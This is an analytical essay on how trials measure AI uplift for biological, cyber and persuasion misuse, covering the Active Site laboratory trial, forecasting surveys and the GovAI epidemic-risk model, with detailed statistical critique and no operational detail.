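Researchers can check a forecast of uplift without waiting for an attack. They can recruit volunteers, give a randomly chosen half access to AI, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. Incident records don't allow this comparison. Without random assignment, the most talented volunteers might all choose AI, and their talent would look like uplift.

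The early trials were small and inconclusive. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, with four to six teams in each condition. OpenAI's trial the same year had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, who did research tasks related to creating a biological threat. Vaccaro and colleagues express both results as an uplift ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it, so 1 means no difference. The ratio was 0.94 for RAND and 1.15 for OpenAI. Neither result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced the difference. RAND's groups were so small that one unusually good or bad team can affect the result more than the AI does.

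### How the design shapes the answer

The two trials also differed in their safeguards. RAND's teams used public models, which refused some of their requests, while OpenAI gave its participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. A trial with safeguards on measures what a company's product adds, while a trial with them off measures what the model could add for someone who removes or bypasses them. The second measurement is more relevant for open-weight models.

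The choice of participants matters too. On OpenAI's ten-point accuracy scale, AI raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that a result for novices also holds for experts. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that researchers should describe the attacker they have in mind before they run a test. The paper lists six things to specify: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A student volunteer may have as little training as a terrorist but not the same money, accomplices or willingness to spend years on an attack.

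Researchers also have to decide what the comparison group may use. If its members had no internet, the measured uplift from AI would include help they could have got from a search engine. Keeping AI away from them has become harder because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the AI does the task alone. If the AI alone does as well as the people using it, they may only be passing on its answers, and if it does better, their involvement is making the results worse.

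A trial measures a model and its users together, so training in AI use can change the result. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied an in-person hacking contest. Participants who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while those with intermediate hacking skills and little AI experience solved few challenges. The study didn't assign AI skill at random, so the participants who were good with AI may have been more capable overall. Still, a trial with untrained users could underestimate what an attacker practised in using AI would gain.

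The length of a trial can raise or lower the uplift it measures. Suppose people typically finish a task in three weeks with AI and six weeks without it. A four-week trial would show a very large uplift in completion rates and an eight-week trial almost none, although AI saved three weeks in both. If the task takes ten weeks even with AI, neither trial would show any uplift.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task predict results on other harmless tasks before relying on the stand-in. But their proposed thresholds are inconsistent. In the main text, they call for a stand-in that explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, while in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25 between the uplift on the two tasks, which explains only about 6% of the variation.

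A trial's result also depends on the outcome it measures. A written plan can earn points for every sensible paragraph, while a laboratory task graded pass or fail earns nothing until it works. The uplift ratio can also be misleading. If 78% of people can do a task without AI, the ratio can't exceed about 1.3 even if everyone succeeds with AI. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has given people a new capability. That could easily be a false alarm. If 1% of people can do a task whether or not they have AI, a trial with 76 people in each group has a one in four chance of finding at least one success with AI and none without.

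With so many possible outcomes, researchers could pick whichever one suits them after seeing the data. If AI makes no difference and a team tests four unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 19% chance that at least one looks significant. Registering the main outcome and the analysis in advance removes most of that freedom.

### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far registered its main outcome. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. The results are in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

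The 153 participants were novices, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques, but they were not typical of the public. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. Those who took a reasoning test at the end scored about 115 on average, compared with a population average of 100.

A random draw put 77 people in the AI group and 76 in the internet group. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, although four of its members later admitted using some. Neither group could ask other people for help. Everyone had four hours of general training in AI use before the draw, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups.

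Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with no instructor and no written procedures. They could try each task as often as they liked. Together, the five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was the share of each group who completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

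| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.76 |

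(Some of the counts are worked out from the published ratios and differences. The P-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.)

The best evidence of uplift is in cell culture, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a difference that is significant if this task is considered alone (P = 0.025). But leaving out the people who dropped out can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable. Hong and colleagues also chose not to adjust for testing four tasks separately, and a common adjustment would have required a P-value below 0.0125.

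The advantage in virus production is partly the cell culture advantage again. Participants had to succeed at cell culture first, so 53 people with AI were in a position to try and only 42 without it. Of these, 26% went on to produce the virus with AI and 21% without. (That comparison is only a guide, since the people who got this far are no longer a random sample of each group.)

Participants with AI did no better at cloning. In their chat logs, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain the result. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no better at requesting the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, confidence that AI was helping fell in the group that had it, while confidence that it would have helped rose in the other group.

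AI may have helped people get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group did better at 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports 16 of 17 steps. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people appear at every step and a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through to the end. In a model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

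After the trial, the team cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because it had given participants too little material to reach that level. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. It made both changes before finding out which results belonged to which group, so it couldn't have chosen them to favour one side. That is reassuring, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, provided some of the funding and had a representative on the trial's advisory board.

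### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and they were split about evenly between the groups with and without AI. Random assignment would probably have produced that split if all nine would have finished with or without AI. But nine is so few that the result also fits a substantial benefit. The data are reasonably compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6 (95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates, 0.24 to 2.62).

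Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group needed 13 successes for a significant result. If 12 people had succeeded with AI, their success rate would have been 2.4 times the internet group's, but Hong and colleagues would still have had to report no significant difference.

The power of a trial is the chance that it finds a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Suppose the true success rates are *p*₁ without AI and *p*₂ with it. By the standard approximation, the number of people needed in each group is

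*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here 1.645 is the value for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for a benefit from AI, and 0.842 is the value for 80% power. With *p*₁ at 6.6% and about 76 people per group, the equation balances when *p*₂ is about 20%:

6.18 × (0.062 + 0.160) / 0.134² ≈ 76

AI therefore had to triple the success rate for the trial to have a four in five chance of detecting it. The same formula gives the power for other effects:

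| True success rate with AI | Ratio to 6.6% | Chance of a significant result | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 1.42 | 16% | about 1,200 |
| 13% | 2 | 39% | about 250 |
| 20% | 3 | 79% | about 80 |
| 33% | 5 | over 99% | about 25 |

The approximation is rough when successes are this rare, but Hong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They put the power at 36% if AI doubled the odds of success (successes divided by failures) and 73% if it tripled them.

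The trial was small because the team expected far more people to succeed. Based on pilot simulations, the team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, and 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Outside forecasters also expected more successes than there were. The trial was designed to detect a doubling of the success rate, but it could reliably detect only a tripling because just 6.6% of the internet group succeeded.

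Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety trials have at least 95% power to detect the smallest worrying uplift, such as a fivefold increase. The Active Site trial easily meets that standard for a fivefold increase, but it was far too small if a doubling would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance. Since the interval for the core tasks ends at 2.62, the data support the claim that AI did not raise success fivefold, but a doubling remains possible.

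### The pooled estimate

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It treats the tasks as related, so the many successes in cell culture help to estimate AI's effect on virus production, where there were few. It also allows for some people being better than others at everything. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated ratio is 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.)

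For the core tasks, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. Those tasks had only nine successes, so the estimate depends mostly on the results from all the other tasks.

A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates. But the team did this analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that AI helps with different tasks to a similar degree, which cloning gives reason to doubt. The 1.42 figure also applies to one typical task, so it doesn't mean that 42% more novices could build a virus.

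The trial may have understated how much the models could help more skilled users. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have identified the problem from a photograph. Many participants may also have been slow to learn how to use AI well. Those who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture, but this is only weak evidence that better use would not have helped, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

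### The same generation of models on a computer

A computer-based study with models from the same period found far more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks. They reported that AI made the novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

That figure is an odds ratio, so it can't be compared directly with Active Site's 1.42. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. An odds ratio is fairly close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two can differ widely when success is common. In Active Site's trial, for example, AI raised the success rate in cell culture by a factor of 1.25 and the odds of success by a factor of 1.79.

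On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Human experts scored 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI raised novices' scores above experts' on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time, so the comparison doesn't show how well experts would have done without that limit.

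The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Of the 57 participants, only the 47 with science or engineering backgrounds were assigned at random, and they did the coding and long design tasks. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI on the written and multiple-choice questions, so the results for six of the eight sets come from only ten people. A few participants also found some of the questions online. These weaknesses still seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as 5% to 28%.

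AI made no clear difference on a long virology design exercise, the set closest to Active Site's subject. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. The researchers suggest that AI had little to add because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other sets may have come from finding information, and an attacker who already had the right paper would gain less. The result is less reliable because the team accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

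The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. This suggests better users would have got more uplift. Safeguards seem to have made little difference, since about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with them.

The uplift was probably so much larger than in the laboratory because the tasks were different. A correct answer completes a task on a computer, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out, perhaps over several days, and notice when it goes wrong. Newer models can't explain the gap, because both studies used o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance could account for part of it, since the two studies' intervals overlap slightly. The lower end of the computer study's interval corresponds to about 2.4 times the accuracy,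 and the upper end of Active Site's is 2.62.

### Biologists writing plans

Anthropic has run several trials in which people write plans, which demands more than a quiz but less than laboratory work. In one, participants drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a significant uplift ratio of 2.1. In a later trial with the same kind of task, its ratio was 1.5, which was not significant, while Claude Opus 4 had a significant ratio of 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues could find no sample size for either trial, and without one, outsiders can't tell whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lower ratio in the second trial was due to chance.

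In 2026 Anthropic tested 33 PhD biologists on virology and on planning for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the available points, about 1.7 times the 37% earned by those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant. The assessors did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

A trial with 33 people detected an effect and one with 153 did not, mainly because they measured outcomes differently. The smaller trial scored every plan, so every participant added information, while 144 of Active Site's participants counted only as not completing the core tasks. The effect may also have been larger in the smaller trial, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, and because the models were newer. Since the trials differ in all these ways at once, their results can't show how much each difference matters.

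A plan's score also doesn't directly measure its chance of success. A plan can earn points for nine sound steps even if the tenth would ruin it. If an attack needs every step to work, the rise in score from 37% to 64% could mean a large increase in danger or almost none.

Repeating Active Site's trial with 2026 models and running a laboratory trial with trained biologists would help to separate these explanations, but nobody appears to have published either kind of trial. METR estimates that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and does not consider money the main obstacle. Staff are harder to find, since the trial took four people more than a year. METR proposes running a trial every six months and notes that most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model in the same trial would add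 little expense.

### Cyber attacks and persuasion

Trials of cyber misuse are less informative than the biological ones, even though cyber misuse ought to be easier to test, because researchers can build a practice network and see whether anyone breaks in. In Meta's 2024 test of its Llama 3 model, 62 volunteers from inside the company each tried one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a different one with AI as well. Meta found no significant uplift. Since everyone worked without AI first, practice could have made AI look more useful than it was, and a harder second challenge could have made it look less useful. Meta could have dealt with both problems by having half the volunteers start with AI and by swapping the order of the challenges.

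*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares a novice using AI with people who had attempted a national hacking challenge. This is a reasonable way to study how beginners learn, but it can't isolate the effect of AI, because the novice may differ from those people in many other ways. Participants in the in-person contest expected less of AI after using it, much as participants did in Active Site's laboratory, but this change in expectations doesn't measure how much AI helped them.

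For cyber attacks, the AI-alone condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend may be the most important condition to test. During tests, AI agents have already broken into real organisations without a human attacker. A trial that only compares people with and without AI could find little uplift because its participants hinder an agent that would do better alone.

Persuasion trials can be far larger, because a conversation takes minutes and the participants are the people being persuaded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how much the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain changed when they discussed political issues with AI models. With a sample this large, even small shifts are easy to detect.

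But this measures how persuasive a model is, which is a capability, rather than how much it helps someone trying to manipulate voters. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give some campaigners AI, leave others with their usual adverts and phone calls, and compare how many minds each group changed on the same budget. A model no more persuasive than a good canvasser could provide a lot of uplift if it can hold a million conversations at once, while a more persuasive model would be little help to a campaign that can't get anyone to talk to it.

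## From a trial result to a forecast of harm

The Active Site trial counted how many novices completed three laboratory tasks. An epidemic also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether anyone stops them and how far the disease spreads, and the trial measured none of these. There have been two main attempts to get from a trial result to a forecast of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to estimate the overall risk before and after seeing the trial's result. Righetti's model for GovAI instead estimates each step separately and multiplies the estimates.

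### Predictions of the Active Site result

Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks with and without AI.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
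| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

(The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.)

Chance can't explain the whole gap between forecast and result. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people in that group would have succeeded. Only four did, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been less than 1%. The forecast for the internet group was closer. At 12%, about nine of the 76 people would have succeeded. Five did, and the chance of five or fewer would have been about one in eleven. So the median forecaster may have been right about how hard the work was, but clearly overestimated how well people would do with AI.

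Parry and colleagues found that the superforecasters predicted the trial's success rates best and the virologists worst. But the virologists expected AI to add less to what people could already do, and their uplift ratio of 1.3 is closer than the superforecasters' 2.0 to both the observed 0.8 and the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated by pooling all the tasks. The forecast ratios give only a rough idea of the uplift each group expected, because they come from dividing one median by another. A company deciding whether to release a model cares more about the ratio than the success rates, so it isn't obvious which group it should have listened to.

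The statistical evidence for differences between the groups of forecasters is weak. None of the four published comparisons was significant at the 5% level. The lowest P-value, 0.065, came from comparing the virologists' forecasts of the AI group's success rate with everyone else's. Comparing the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave P-values of 0.24 for the AI group's success rate and 0.73 for the success rate without AI.

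Parry and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from the forecasters. In more than 75% of these, the superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts, the biosecurity experts the next lowest and the virologists the highest. If the groups were the same, we would expect that order about one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

Both results were also low, which favoured anyone who tends to give low forecasts. If half the novices had succeeded with AI, the virologists would have looked like the best forecasters of that group. We would need several trials with different results to distinguish good judgement from a tendency to forecast low.

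### Developers who expected to save time

A trial of software developers had already produced a similar surprise. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

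The researchers also asked specialists in economics and machine learning to predict the result. For a task that takes two hours without AI, the predictions and the result were:

| | Change in time with AI | Time for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
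| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so every group was wrong about the direction.

The experts may have relied on the wrong reference class. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks such as writing a very basic web server. Those tasks need little background knowledge, while the developers in this trial worked on projects they knew well, with over a million lines of code. Someone who predicts laboratory uplift from a virology quiz is also extrapolating from a simpler task to real work. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to this setting. They warn that the result doesn't show AI is useless for other programming work.

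The developers' estimate afterwards may be the most useful number here for studying misuse. They had just done the work, and still believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. A user's report that AI helped is therefore weak evidence of uplift, and this presumably applies to criminals too. METR (2026), in the methodology for a later survey about the benefits of AI tools, calls surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

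METR (2026) also ran a second experiment, starting in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks, makes no difference to the rest, and all the tasks are equally long. AI then saves her 25% of her total time. If she holds back 40% of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of about 19%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved.

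The developers' original forecast of a 24% time saving falls within the later interval for the returning group. But the forecast was about the tools of early 2025, so the later result doesn't make it right.

These two trials suggest that people expect too much uplift from AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science, so the bias may not be specific to AI. But both trials tested AI from around the first half of 2025, and two results are too few to justify lowering every forecast of uplift by a standard amount.

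### How the result changed forecasts of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. According to the detailed figures, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although the published summary says that most lowered them.

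The small change makes sense because the trial tested what novices can do, while the question also covered skilled attackers and laboratory accidents. The respondents cut their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

The 15 people who had best predicted the trial first estimated 0.18% and later 0.10%. Their success is not a strong reason to trust their lower estimate, because it showed only that they could predict how students would do in a laboratory. This skill doesn't obviously carry over to estimating how many people want to start an epidemic. Their first answers also overlapped heavily with everyone else's.

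The survey then asked about hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. If half succeeded, it was 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did. So the respondents thought a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk. (That takes 0.3% as the starting point, as Parry and colleagues do. Compared with the revised median of 0.2%, the risk would rise 3.5-fold.)

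These numbers describe what people believe about the link between trial results and outbreaks. Nobody has measured the link itself, because that would require comparing many trial results with the number of outbreaks that followed each one, and there have been no such outbreaks.

The respondents' forecasts of the repeat trials can at least be scored. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But telling those two rates apart would take a much larger trial than the original. If the true rate were 7%, between two and ten people out of 77 would succeed about 95% of the time. A true rate of 11% would produce eight or nine successes on average, which falls within that range.

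### Agreement is not accuracy

The estimates of the outbreak risk were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing the trial's result and the other forecasts led the respondents to agree more. Their estimates may also have become more accurate, but the agreement isn't evidence of that.

Forecasters can converge without learning anything about the risk. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and five forecasters say 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%. After comparing answers, they all move to between 0.15% and 0.3%. The median is still 0.2%, and the highest estimate is now only twice the lowest instead of 20 times. The group looks far more certain, but its median is no closer to the true risk, and the forecaster who correctly said 1% now gives an estimate that is too low.

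Sharing forecasts also makes each additional opinion less useful. When forecasters work alone, their mistakes differ and partly cancel out in the median. After they have seen each other's answers, they are more likely to make the same mistake.

There is a good case for sharing reasons, since someone may have noticed a fact that the others missed. The survey's organisers could have shown all respondents the trial's result but only half of them the forecasts. That would have shown how much of the convergence came from the result and how much from seeing the forecasts. Comparing the first and second answers of the same 65 people would also help, because the range would shrink if those who dropped out had held extreme views.

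### The GovAI model

Righetti estimates the risk of a narrower danger than the survey did. The attackers he considers are individuals or groups of up to five who make a known virus and deliberately release it, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His 0.15% a year and the survey's 0.3% are therefore estimates of different risks, so neither confirms the other.

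The model multiplies six factors:

expected yearly deaths = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × spread × deaths per epidemic

It does this for three groups of people, because a trained biologist is far more likely to be able to make a virus than someone without a science degree. These are the central estimates without AI:

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Could a trial test it? |
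|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | No, but official statistics help |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Yes, with a harmless stand-in |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% | Planning in part, evading detection no |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | No |
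| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | No |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | No |

"Biology PhDs" here means people with laboratory experience, and "science graduates" includes engineers and mathematicians.

For the **number of people**, Righetti starts from American degree statistics, estimates how many graduates could afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world. This is one of the two factors with the best evidence. The 90% interval for science graduates, for example, is 10 million to 40 million.

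The intervals for laboratory success are 5% to 50% for the PhDs, 0.1% to 4% for the graduates and 0.005% to 0.2% for everyone else. The specialists he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biologist would struggle outside her own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses.

A trial can inform the model, but its success rate shouldn't go directly into it. Active Site's participants had eight weeks, while an attacker could keep trying for a year. Righetti assumes that about half of attackers give up each time the effort required doubles, so only 8% of those who put in a month would still be working after a year. But in the survey he used, the median estimate of a graduate's chance of success rose from 0.8% after three months to 7% after a year. People who kept going for at least a year, far longer than any trial so far, therefore accounted for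 about 63% of the graduates' expected successes.

Hong and colleagues add that their participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. An attacker would have to do all three, so the trial's success rates can't be treated as the attacker's.

**Operational success** covers the obstacles outside the laboratory, including getting materials and avoiding the police. The intervals are wide, at 40% to 100% for PhDs and 10% to 70% for the others. Righetti looked at how often other terrorist plots and complex crimes had failed, then raised the estimated chance of success because someone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably more competent than the average plotter. Researchers can ask volunteers to write plans and have experts grade them, but a plan that gets a good grade could still be detected.

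**Intent.** No trial can measure how many people would try to cause an epidemic. Righetti compared estimates from several sources, which differed by orders of magnitude. Past cases of people pursuing biological weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Plots to kill American presidents, which he used as a rough comparison, suggested about 0.1. Forecasters in the earlier survey estimated 1 to 100 per million for biology PhDs, which he treated as an upper bound because some of their estimates seemed unreasonably high.

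Public records may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving ricin this century, but some specialists say the true number of people intending to use it was more than ten a year. If so, the public figure is too low by a factor of about 30. Governments may hold better data.

The probability of **spread** is the product of three judgements: a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads widely. That gives 16%, which Righetti rounds to 20%, with an interval of 10% to 40%. Nobody can test this estimate without releasing a virus.

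The figure for deaths comes from natural epidemics, for which there are several centuries of data. The interval runs from 100,000 to 10 million. Natural epidemics are a sensible reference class, though an attacker might choose the virus that is easiest to make rather than the deadliest.

A computer simulation combines these inputs to estimate the yearly risk, which is 0.15% without AI (0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% with it (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The AI scenario assumes that a trial has found that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by ten percentage points, and that AI can also help novices write a satisfactory plan.

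The eleven reviewers gave similar medians of 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), but they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so some of this agreement probably comes from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. There was also a lot of disagreement that the medians don't show. The median expert thought that about 350,000 people could make a virus with AI's help, compared with Righetti's 981,000, and some reviewers' 90% intervals for the same factor didn't overlap.

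### Two traps in the tables

One row of the model's summary tables has the wrong label. Its operational figures (67% for PhDs and 26% or 33% for the other groups, depending on the table) are the share of attackers who would succeed, but the label describes them as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The detailed chapter, which has 65% for PhDs, calls them success rates and explains that PhDs should do better because they have more plausible cover. The next row also fits a success rate, since 65% of the 33,000 PhDs who could make a virus is about the 22,000 shown there.

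Someone who took the label literally might not notice the mistake, because the risk without AI would only change from 0.15% to 0.16%. But most of that risk would come from people without biology PhDs, and the risk with AI would be 2.7%.

Multiplying the central estimates also doesn't always reproduce the model's results. For example, 0.15% × 2.5 million is 3,750 deaths a year, but the model's result is 2,000. They differ because the results are medians, while some of the "central" figures appear to be averages, which a few enormous epidemics pull well above the median. If deaths follow a log-normal curve with the stated interval, the median epidemic kills 1 million people and the average is about 2.7 million.

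Adding groups together causes the same difficulty. The tables list 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 graduates and 49,000 others who could carry out an attack. These add up to 171,000, but the reported total is 89,000, because the group figures appear to be averages and the total appears to be a median. The simulation avoids this problem by drawing a random value for every factor, calculating the result, repeating this 100,000 times and taking the median result.

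The difference between the median and the average also matters for scoring. If a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.2% or 1.5%, her median is 0.2%, but she should forecast the average, 0.6%, because that is how often she should expect the event. Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0% are medians of very lopsided distributions. The numbers to score are the averages, which are about 0.35% and 2.6% if the distributions are roughly log-normal.

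### Putting the trial into the model

We can now see how much the Active Site trial says about the risk of an epidemic. With the central estimates in the table, the yearly risk without AI is:

| Group | Calculation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 × 20% × 65% × 0.3 per million × 20% | 0.117% |
| Science graduates | 20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million × 20% | 0.031% |
| Others | 200 million × 0.05% × 26% × 0.01 per million × 20% | 0.005% |
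| Total | | 0.153% |

This happens to match the simulated median of 0.15% closely.

If AI multiplies the chance of laboratory success by the trial's pooled ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) for the graduates and the others, and makes no difference to the PhDs, the risk is 0.117% from the PhDs plus 1.42 × 0.036% from everyone else, or about 0.17%.

To compare this with the uncertainty about intent, we can also set the number of people who would try to a tenth of the central estimate or ten times it. These are the bounds of Righetti's 90% interval for PhDs and graduates, which we apply to everyone for simplicity.

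| AI's effect on novices' success | A tenth as many try | Central estimate | Ten times as many try |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.74 | 0.014% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| × 1.42 | 0.017% | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| × 2.62 | 0.021% | 0.21% | 2.1% |

Moving from the bottom to the top of the trial's interval raises the risk by about half, while moving across the interval for intent raises it a hundredfold. The hundredfold figure somewhat overstates the effect of intent, because all three groups are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. But even if we vary intent only for people without biology PhDs, the risk ranges fourfold, from 0.12% to 0.48%. A perfect trial of novices would therefore leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

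The ratio is also a rough fit, but using the pooled model's 1.32 for the three core tasks would give almost the same risk. A bigger worry is that AI might help people in ways an eight-week trial can't measure. If it kept discouraged attackers going for a year, it could raise their success far more than it raised the students'.

The effect is small largely because biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, and the trial didn't include them. If AI made the PhDs 1.5 times as likely to succeed, it would add as much risk as making everyone else 2.62 times as likely. In this model, a laboratory trial with trained biologists would be at least as informative as another with novices. That conclusion depends on the guess that biology PhDs are ten times as likely as other graduates to attempt an attack.

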